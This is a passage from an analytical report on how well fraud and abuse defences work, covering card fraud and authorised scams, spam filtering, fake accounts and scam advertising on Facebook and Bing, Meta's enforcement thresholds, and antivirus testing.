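The issuers, who decide whether to approve each payment, lost almost the same amount per dollar in both years. Nearly all the increase fell on merchants and cardholders. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the merchants' increase to the growth of online shopping, where merchants bear most of the losses. Cardholders' share rose for every type of fraud, and it rose especially on prepaid cards, where fraud losses exceeded 3% of the money spent in 2023.

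A bank that judged its classifier by its own losses would have seen stable results while total fraud more than doubled. Banks also have little incentive to stop fraud that shops will pay for. Liability rules may explain some of the difference between countries that fraud models and chip cards don't.

### From counterfeit cards to scams

When one kind of fraud gets harder, criminals look for another. Sullivan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that after Britain, France and the Netherlands adopted chip cards, fraudsters soon exploited other weak points in payment security. Fraud on online, phone and mail-order purchases, which don't use the chip, rose from 73% of European card fraud in 2016 to 84% in 2021.

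Besides card fraud, the British figures cover authorised push payment fraud, also called authorised scams, in which criminals trick account holders into sending them money.

| UK losses (£ million) | 2016 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 36.9 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Online, phone and mail-order card purchases | 432.3 | 452.6 | 423.5 |
| Bank transfers made by a thief | 137.0 | 197.3 | 104.4 |
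| Authorised scams | No comparable data | 420.7 | 576.4 |

Authorised scams made up 35% of the losses UK Finance recorded in 2020 and 45% in 2025. The trend in Europe is similar. Fraud on bank transfers there cost €2.2 billion in 2024, more than card fraud, and customers bore about 85% of the losses, mainly because of scams.

Falling losses in one row and rising losses in another don't prove that the same criminals moved. The Federal Reserve says that chip cards pushed American fraud from shops to the internet, but the Kansas City Fed found that the online debit fraud rate rose by less than 3 basis points from 2015 to 2017 and then fell, possibly because criminals could still use counterfeit cards on the largest networks and had little need to move.

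The shift within British scams is clearer. In 2020 more than half of the losses came from redirection, in which a criminal poses as someone the victim means to pay, such as a solicitor or the bank. Banks now warn customers when the name they type doesn't match the account. By 2025 redirection had fallen to just under a quarter of the losses. The name check can't help when the victim pays the intended person, who turns out to be a criminal. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

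### Why classifiers miss payments that the customer approves

Most fraud classifiers flag behaviour that is unusual for the customer. That works when a thief is using the account, but in a scam the customer makes the payment.

| What the bank can check | Thief with a stolen password | Customer deceived by a scammer |
|---|---|---|
| Device and location | Often new | The customer's usual ones |
| Password and one-time code | Correct, if stolen | Correct |
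| Typing and movement through the app | Unlike the customer's | The customer's own |
| Amount | Often large at once | Often small at first |
| Recipient | New | New at first, then familiar |
| Answer when the bank phones | The real customer denies it | The customer confirms it |

The main warning sign is a new recipient, but honest people often pay new recipients. Suppose one transfer in 10,000 goes to a scammer. A classifier that catches half of these and flags 0.5% of honest transfers has a precision of about 1%. If the bank phoned every flagged customer, about 99 in 100 calls would be unnecessary, and some of the real victims would insist that the payment was fine.

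Scams that last for months are even harder to detect. Romance scams in Britain involved an average of 9.7 payments per victim in 2025, usually starting small. If a victim sends £50, then £200, then £1,000 to the same account, the earlier payments make the later ones look normal, because the classifier compares each payment with the customer's history. Victims of investment and romance scams may not realise for years that they were defrauded, and until they do, the bank's records show those payments as legitimate.

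Better evidence probably has to come from outside the payment and the customer's payment history. UK Finance says that 66% of scam cases start online and 17% through phone networks. In one test with a large online platform, sharing banks' intelligence increased detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. Mobile networks also send banks live signals that can point to a scam.

Britain has also changed who is liable for scam losses. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised scams on domestic transfers, up to £85,000, which gives them a stronger reason to stop such payments. Scam losses still rose by 19% in 2025. It is too early to judge the policy by this increase, because UK Finance counts a loss when the bank confirms it, and many of the investment and romance scams it recorded in 2025 had begun earlier.

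### What companies say about newer models

Companies' own reports of gains from newer models rarely include a comparison group. FICO (2017) said that new Falcon models improved the detection of online card fraud by 30% without more false alarms. If the old models caught 40% of the fraud, a 30% improvement would raise that to 52% and reduce the fraud that got through from 60% to 48%, a drop of one fifth. FICO based the claim on an analysis of past payments, before criminals could react to the new models. UK losses on remote card purchases rose from £408 million in 2017 to £470 million in 2019. The rise doesn't refute FICO's claim, since British banks may not all have used the new models and criminals may have attempted more fraud, but a gain in a test can easily fail to show up as lower total losses.

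FICO also says that fraud losses at UBS Card Center have fallen to one tenth of their earlier level since the company adopted Falcon in 1999. Chip cards and authentication spread over the same 25 years and may account for part of the decline. UBS Card Center is unlikely to be a typical customer, since FICO picked it for an award.

Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2026) says that losses from enumeration, in which criminals guess card details by testing many combinations, fell by 16% in a year, and that fraud on device tokens, the substitute card numbers that phones use, fell by 9.6%. Visa largely credits its operations centre's blocking of suspected fraud. Enumeration leaves an obvious trail of failed attempts, so automated detection should handle it well.

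The payment processor Adyen also reports an overall decline in payments crime, but warns that the threat is moving to AI and to consumer misuse that is hard to spot (Adams, 2026, *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found*).

In PYMNTS's *42% of Issuers Say AI Has Cut Fraud Losses* (2026), 42% of the card issuers surveyed said AI had reduced their fraud losses by $5 million or more. These figures are estimates, because an issuer can't observe what it would have lost without AI. A randomised test that used the old model on half of the cards and the new one on the rest would measure the saving directly.

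Nilson's publisher, David Robertson, credits AI tools with the industry's best models so far and says that criminals are "no longer outpacing the good guys". The worldwide fraud loss rate fell from 6.58 to 6.43 cents per $100 in 2024, a difference of about $780 million a year on $51.9 trillion of card volume. The same announcement also credits PINs, chips, encryption and tokens, and the fall is too small and too recent to show how much AI or any of the others contributed.

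UK Finance publishes an estimate of prevented fraud, which comes closer to measuring detection. In 2016, banks stopped £986 million of attempted card fraud, or 61%, and lost £618 million. In 2025, they stopped £1,333 million, or 69%, and lost £595 million. At the 2016 rate, they would have lost about £148 million more in 2025. But the banks count prevented fraud themselves, and a blocked payment has no confirmed outcome, so the total may include honest payments. It may also count a thief who tries the same card ten times as ten frauds.

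### Scams made with AI

Visa and other companies report that criminals now use AI to deceive victims. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin also mention AI-assisted impersonation and deepfakes (fake video or audio of a person) at account opening. BioCatch counted 62% more scam attempts at nine UK institutions in 2025, but that figure covers all scams, not only those that use AI. Both companies sell protection against scams.

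UK Finance's data don't show which scams used AI. UK Finance sorts scams into eight types by the story the criminal tells, such as a romance or an investment, not by how the criminal produced the messages.

The totals give only rough evidence of whether generative AI has increased scam losses. Authorised scam losses peaked at £583 million in 2021, before ChatGPT launched, fell for two years, and were £576 million in 2025. Cloned voices should be especially useful for impersonating the police or a bank, yet losses from those scams fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020. Losses from investment and romance scams, which depend on long, persuasive conversations, reached record highs. This could be because criminals use chatbots to talk to more victims at once, or because they moved away from the scams that banks' warnings had made harder.

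### Whether the rate and the total fell

Worldwide card fraud losses rose 4.4-fold, from $7.6 billion in 2010 to $33.4 billion in 2024. Most of the increase came from people using cards more, since spending roughly tripled while losses per dollar spent rose by 44%. That loss rate has fallen slowly since 2016, but total losses have been flat only since 2022, when they were $33.45 billion. Nilson expects them to reach $48.5 billion in 2034, even as the rate falls to about 5.7 cents per $100 spent.

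The worldwide rate of card fraud losses is lower than it was in the early 1990s. Visa and Mastercard together lost about 11 basis points to fraud in 1994, compared with 6.4 for all cards in 2024, though the 1994 figure covers only those two brands. Most of the decline had happened by 2010.

Trends in card fraud losses differ by country. UK losses were 4% lower in 2025 than in 2016, even before adjusting for inflation, and losses as a share of spending fell by about a third. The number of defrauded UK cards doubled to 3.8 million over the same period, so the average loss per card fell. On US debit cards, the loss rate more than doubled while spending grew, so total losses also rose. Australian card losses nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024, from A$468 million to A$913 million.

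None of these card fraud rates include authorised scams. *Card Fraud Losses Reach $28.65 Billion* (Nilson Report, 2020) notes that its worldwide total also excludes billions of dollars in fraudulent push payments. UK Finance counts both unauthorised fraud and authorised scams in Britain. Between 2020 and 2025, losses from unauthorised fraud fell by £80 million while losses from authorised scams rose by £156 million, increasing the combined total by 6% to £1.28 billion.

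## Long-run results for spam, fake accounts, advertising and malware

Nobody adds up the losses from spam, fake accounts, scam advertising or malware as banks do for card fraud. Most of the long-run evidence is percentages that companies estimate for their own services. The rest comes from a few studies by outsiders who measured what attackers earned or paid.

### Spam

The antivirus company Kaspersky estimates that spam fell from about 80% of all email in 2011 to 57% in 2017 and 47% in 2024. This share depends mostly on how much spammers send.

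The share of spam in people's inboxes also depends on the filters. In *The mail you want, not the spam you don't* (2015), Google wrote that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox and that under 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. Google now says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware.

These claims are consistent. If 1,000 wanted messages and 1,000 spam messages arrive, a filter that stops 99.9% of the spam lets one through, and the inbox is 0.1% spam. With four spam messages for every wanted one, as in 2011, the same filter would leave an inbox with 0.4% spam. Inboxes may therefore have improved partly because a smaller share of incoming mail is spam.

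Google publishes an upper limit ("less than 0.1%") instead of a measurement, so the figures can't show whether Gmail has improved since 2015. They probably also miss the most harmful messages, since a convincing phishing email that nobody reports can easily pass as wanted mail.

In 2023 Google introduced RETVec, a text-processing method that better handles misspellings and lookalike characters. Google reported that the method raised the spam detection rate by 38% and cut false positives by 19.4%. The 38% gain must apply to one component of the filter, measured separately, because a filter that already stops 99.9% of spam can't stop 38% more.

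Since February 2024, Google has also required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to prove which domain the mail comes from, offer a one-click way to unsubscribe, and keep the rate of spam complaints below 0.3%. Google said that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, but this includes mail from honest senders who corrected their settings, so it doesn't measure the fall in spam. Google began to enforce the rules more strictly in November 2025.

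*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured what spam earned. The researchers took over part of Storm, a botnet that sent spam, and changed the links in some messages to lead to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. Over 26 days, about 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700 in total, or one purchase for every 12 million messages. The researchers controlled only about 1.5% of the botnet and estimated that the whole pharmacy operation earned about $3.5 million a year.

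Spammers make so few sales per message that their income depends heavily on how many messages get past the filters. If half as many got through, sales would fall by about half. But a botnet runs on hijacked computers and sends messages almost for free, so even one sale per 12 million messages can be worthwhile.

Filters had kept spammers' income small, but spam was still costly for everyone else. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion.

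### Cutting off the spammers' payments

Spammers can replace a blocked message or web address within minutes. But the shops they advertise need a bank to accept card payments, and few banks will take them as customers. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) bought goods from shops advertised in spam and found that three banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study.

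In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when brand owners used this weakness. The owners made test purchases of counterfeit goods, identified the bank that received the money, and complained through the card networks. The banks then closed the shops' accounts. This hurt the sellers badly, and one complained on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

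Closing one shop's bank account can stop the income of every spammer who sends customers there, whereas a filter has to classify every message. This method depends on tracing a card payment, so it does little against spam that steals passwords or spreads malware, or against scammers who take cryptocurrency.

Disconnecting the spammers' servers had a larger but shorter-lived effect. In November 2008, internet carriers cut off McColo, a hosting company in California whose servers controlled several large botnets. Spam worldwide fell by roughly two thirds almost overnight. According to Google's figures, it was back at its earlier level by March 2009.

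### Fake accounts on Facebook

The longest public series on fake accounts comes from Facebook and its owner, Meta. In a filing before its stock market launch, Facebook said that 5% to 6% of its 845 million monthly users could be false or duplicate accounts, according to Adweek's *Facebook estimates 5 or 6 percent of total users are fake accounts*.

According to The Irish Times' *Does Facebook really know how many fake accounts it has?*, Facebook cut its early estimate of fake accounts significantly in 2016, more than quadrupled it a year later, and then raised it by another 36%, to 116 million. To make these estimates, Facebook checked a sample of accounts for names or behaviour that looked fake, which it said took "significant judgment". The company attributed some of the changes to waves of attacks, but a change in how it judged the sample could also have shifted the estimates.

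Facebook began publishing regular enforcement figures in 2018, starting with the estimate in Rosen (2018), *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time*. The table combines that estimate with figures from Segarra (2019), *Facebook Removed 2.2 Billion Fake Accounts This Year*, and from Meta's reports to the European Union, the latest of which is *Report March 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Share of active accounts that were fake | Measured against | Fake accounts removed |
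|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2018 | 3–4% | Monthly users | 583 million |
| Q1 2019 | 5% | Monthly users | 2.2 billion |
| Q1 2025 | 3% | Monthly users | 1 billion |
| Q2 2025 | 4% | Monthly users | 687 million |
| Q3 2025 | 4% | Daily users | 692 million |
| Q4 2025 | 5% | Daily users | 1.1 billion |

Meta put the share of fake accounts on Facebook at 5% for a long time before 2025, according to Social Media Today. The share rose from 3% to 5% during 2025, but Meta changed the comparison group halfway through the year, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that fake accounts became more common. Suppose 3 billion people use Facebook in a month, 2 billion use it on a given day, and 90 million fake accounts are active every day. The same fake accounts would make up 3% of the monthly total and 4.5% of the daily total.

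Removal counts are even harder to interpret. PPC Land (2026) cites a count by VAB, a video advertising trade body, of 6.5 billion removals in 2019, 2.6 billion in 2023 and 3.5 billion in 2025. *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* (Schultz, 2019) explains why the number swings so much. If a spammer tries to create a million accounts from one IP address, Facebook removes them within minutes and adds a million to the total, although no user ever saw them. But if Facebook blocks the address before anyone can register, it adds nothing.

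Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that, of the accounts it removed in the last quarter of 2025, it had found 99.9% before any user reported them. This share also does not measure how many fake accounts remain, because it covers only accounts that Meta removed. Meta estimated that 5% of daily users were fake in the same quarter, which would be 100 million accounts if 2 billion people used Facebook each day.

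### Why a steady percentage can hide a contest

Schultz argues that prevalence is a better measure than removals, and it is, but it can stay the same while both sides work harder. The number of active fake accounts is roughly the number that get past the sign-up checks each day multiplied by the number of days they last. If 2 million get through each day and last 50 days, 100 million are active. Suppose Meta then learns to find them in 25 days, and attackers respond by getting 4 million through each day. The total is still 100 million, but attackers now need twice as many new accounts to maintain it. If Meta stopped trying, the number would rise, as it would have without the Facebook classifier that cut abusive accounts from an estimated 5.2% to 3.8%.

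Schultz writes that when Facebook isn't sure whether accounts are abusive, it gives them time to "prove to us their intent", because a teenager who sends many messages, or someone new to the internet, can look like a spammer. He therefore expects that a small percentage of accounts will always be fake.

The percentage also includes harmless accounts, such as profiles that people set up for their pets against Facebook's rules. If such profiles made up 2 points of a 4% estimate, a defence that removed half of the abusive accounts would lower the estimate only to 3%.

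Prevalence counts only active accounts, so it leaves out some dangerous ones. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, most of which lay dormant. Meta believes their makers were storing them until they were old enough to be useful. The dormant accounts would count toward prevalence only once someone started using them.

### What an account costs

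The price of fake accounts is a second measure of how well defenses work, and the defender doesn't compile it. If a site makes accounts harder to create, sellers should have to charge more.

The 27 merchants that Thomas, McCoy and colleagues studied in 2013 charged roughly 2 to 10 cents for a Twitter account. During the months they were active, they registered 10% to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam. The researchers estimated that the merchants earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in total.

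Twelve years later, the University of Cambridge researchers found that passing Facebook's phone check cost about 8 cents on average. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because the sites differ and a phone check is only part of the cost of an account. Even so, one of the main obstacles to opening a fake account was still cheap to get past in 2025.

A low price for fake accounts doesn't prove that the defence is weak, because the price doesn't reflect how long an account lasts. A 5-cent account that survives one hour costs $1.20 per day of use, while a $3 account that survives 100 days costs 3 cents per day. A company could judge its defences better by buying accounts regularly, as the Twitter researchers did, and recording their price and survival time.

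### Fraudulent advertisers on Bing

The most detailed study of survival is *Exploring the Dynamics of Search Advertiser Fraud* (DeBlasio, Guha and colleagues, 2017), which examined more than two years of records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It covered advertisers who sold counterfeit goods, miracle cures or fake technical support, or who paid with stolen cards. The researchers counted an advertiser as fraudulent if Bing had shut down its account, and they used records at least six months old so that Bing had time to catch most fraudulent advertisers.

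More than a third of new advertiser accounts on Bing were fraudulent, and towards the end of the study more than half were. Bing caught 35% of the fraudulent accounts before they showed an ad. Half of all fraudulent accounts lasted less than a day after registration. Of those that showed ads, most lasted less than eight hours after the first ad, and 90% lasted no more than four days.

The median fraudulent advertiser on Bing lasted less than a day, but the few that survived longer did nearly all the damage. The top 10% usually received more than 95% of all clicks on fraudulent ads, and the 10% that spent the most accounted for 80% to 90% of all spending by fraudulent advertisers. The median lifetime therefore describes the unsuccessful fraudsters. Catching the least successful 90% twice as quickly would have made little difference to users.

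Weekly spending by fraudulent advertisers nearly halved over the two years. To compare early and late weeks fairly, DeBlasio and colleagues counted only accounts that Bing caught within 90 days of the activity. They warn that the true amount may have been at least twice as high. Spending measured this way would also fall if Bing became slower at catching fraud, but that is less likely because account lifetimes were similar in both years.

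On a typical day, fraudulent ads received less than 2% of clicks in most countries and less than 6% in Brazil, but they still cost Microsoft millions of dollars a month. Fraudsters mostly competed with one another because they advertised the same few types of products, such as weight-loss pills and designer sunglasses. More than 90% of a typical fraudster's ads appeared alongside another fraudster's ad, compared with less than 0.6% of a typical honest advertiser's ads.

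The most dramatic effect on fraudsters that DeBlasio and colleagues saw in the whole period came from a change in Bing's policy. Early in the second year, 14 fraudulent advertisers spent more than $100,000 in a quarter, and 11 of them sold technical support over the phone. These companies persuaded people to call a number and then charged hundreds of dollars for help. Bing had prohibited them only from falsely suggesting that they worked for another company. It then banned all ads for third-party technical support, and fraudulent spending in that category collapsed.

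The ban worked because Bing then only had to recognise ads for technical support, which was easier than telling dishonest support companies from honest ones. It also stopped honest support companies from advertising.

Better classifiers probably couldn't have achieved as much. The most successful fraudsters bid like ordinary advertisers, chose ordinary keywords and paid very large bills over long periods. DeBlasio and colleagues conclude that these fraudsters had learned from years of detection to look normal, so new ways of spotting unusual behaviour would bring diminishing returns.

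### Scam advertising at Meta

Microsoft cooperated with the Bing study, but the evidence on Meta's advertising comes from internal documents that Meta didn't mean to publish. Reuters reported on them in November and December 2025, in articles collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

According to a document from December 2024, Meta showed its users an estimated 15 billion ads a day that bore clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. Meta also projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true number was lower because many of the ads were legitimate, but he didn't provide a new figure.

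Reuters reported that Meta's systems had flagged many of the advertisers responsible. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Suspected advertisers below that level could keep advertising but had to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions. Stone said the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

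Such a penalty is a form of friction, and the scams most likely to survive it are those that take the most money from each victim. Suppose one scammer earns $1 per click and another earns $10. If the penalty raises the price of a click from 80 cents to $1.20, the first scammer leaves and the second stays.

Meta also let small advertisers collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before blocking them, and some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500. In the first half of 2025, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from costing the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

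Some scams were outside the classifier's scope. Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its rules. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Lowering the classifier's threshold would not have stopped those, however accurate its scores.

### The threshold as a business choice

Setting the threshold at 95% is a judgement about whose losses matter. By the same comparison of harms as for human review, banning makes sense when the probability of fraud is above *H* / (*H* + *L*), where *H* is the harm from banning an honest advertiser and *L* the harm from leaving a scammer in place. A threshold of 95% is right only if *H* is 19 times *L*, so the company treats banning one honest business as equal in harm to leaving 19 scammers in place.

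Suppose a classifier finds 300 suspicious advertisers and puts them in three groups of 100, with a 97%, 90% and 70% chance of fraud.

| Threshold | Scammers banned | Honest advertisers banned | Scammers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97 | 3 | 160 |
| 85% | 187 | 13 | 70 |
| 65% | 257 | 43 | 0 |

Every row uses the same classifier. At the lowest threshold, it stops all the scammers but also 43 honest businesses, some of which may depend on these ads for most of their customers. PPC Land quotes an advertising educator who doubted that Meta could lower its 95% threshold without also stopping legitimate businesses.

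Meta doesn't bear most of *L*, because the victims lose the money. Meta earns revenue from the scammer's ads but risks fines and damage to its reputation. According to one document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, which the company thought almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. In other documents, the company anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. A company that counted only its own gains and losses would set a high threshold even if its classifier were excellent.

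Meta accepts more mistakes in its other enforcement than in advertiser bans. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), enforcement precision on Facebook averaged about 91% in the first half of 2026, so about one action in eleven was wrong. The advertiser threshold required at least 95% certainty for each ban, which is stricter than a 95% average. The comparison is loose, since losing an advertising account can do more damage than losing a post.

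Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers shows how much the outcome depended on effort. In 2024 Meta calculated that scams and other banned ads brought in about 19% of its revenue from these advertisers. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and dropped other measures that had worked in tests, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. No account of these events suggests that scammers had found a new way past the classifiers. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had not ordered it to disband.

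### Verification, lawsuits and later changes at Meta

Verifying advertisers' identities can work where scoring their behaviour fails. Taiwan ordered the large platforms to verify every advertiser, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for ignoring the order would exceed its profits there, and the company complied. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reports a 96% fall in investment scam ads, but it had also introduced its own scanning system and a portal for public reports.

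Part of the harm moved abroad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often in other countries, and Meta acknowledged in an internal document that the harm moved with them. Verifying all advertisers in every country would close this gap. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue, and decided to do it only where the law required.

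Without verification, a banned scammer can return cheaply. A Reuters reporter paid agencies at most $30 each for several advertising accounts, told them the ads would break the rules, and then ran ads promising a 10% weekly return. The accounts came through Meta's Chinese partners, whose flagged ads stayed up until a person reviewed them. A fake personal account costs only cents, but a scammer can recover the $30 from a single victim.

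Since the articles appeared, Meta has announced a plan for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%, according to BroBible's *Meta Announces Removal Of 11M Facebook And Instagram Scam Accounts*. The remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

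Meta also told Reuters that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. This could mean that there were fewer scams, or that people had stopped bothering to report them. In 2023 the company's safety staff estimated that it ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, which would discourage people from reporting.

Even counts by outsiders can mislead if the company knows how the outsiders count. Japanese regulators judged Meta by searching its public ad library for scams. Meta's staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Within months their searches found almost none. Stone said this wasn't misleading, because the deleted ads also disappeared from Meta's platforms. But the results no longer showed how common scams were among the ads that those searches missed.

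Pressure has also come from lawsuits. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and the Consumer Federation of America filed a class action against the company in April 2026. Meta sued scam advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam in February 2026. In its August 2026 threat report, Meta described an operation with the US Department of Justice, the Thai police and other companies that removed 1.4 million accounts and other assets and contributed to 63 arrests. Arrests can stop people who would otherwise replace their accounts within days. In the same report, Meta warned that enforcement against scam compounds in Southeast Asia has coincided with signs that the compounds are moving to other countries.

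### Malware

Of these fields, only malware has regular testing by independent laboratories. AV-TEST, a German laboratory, tests antivirus products against new attacks about every two months. In October 2012, products stopped 89% of brand-new attacks on average, and Microsoft's free product stopped 64%. In recent years, the leading products, including Microsoft's, have usually scored between 99% and 100%.

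The improvement is large enough to be real, but the top scores are less precise than they look. A test typically includes a few hundred brand-new attacks. A product that stops all 300 could still miss about one in a hundred, and showing a much lower miss rate would take thousands of attacks. Antivirus companies also know they are taking the test and can see the results, so they have a strong incentive to do well on the kind of attack it includes.

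A laboratory can test only with malware that somebody has already found. Studies that look back at old files give less favourable results. Many files in Miller and colleagues' collection, for example, gained detections on VirusTotal only after their first scan, although the full antivirus products may have caught some of them sooner.

Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that used software flaws before anyone had publicly disclosed them. They found 18 such flaws. The attacks went on for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. Most of the attacks hit only a few computers, so they contributed almost nothing to overall infection rates.

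The two kinds of evidence concern different attackers. When someone sends the same file to a million people, antivirus companies get a sample within hours, so the test scores are a fair guide to how that attack will fare. But antivirus companies may not get a sample of an attack on ten chosen companies for months, and no test can include the attack until they do.
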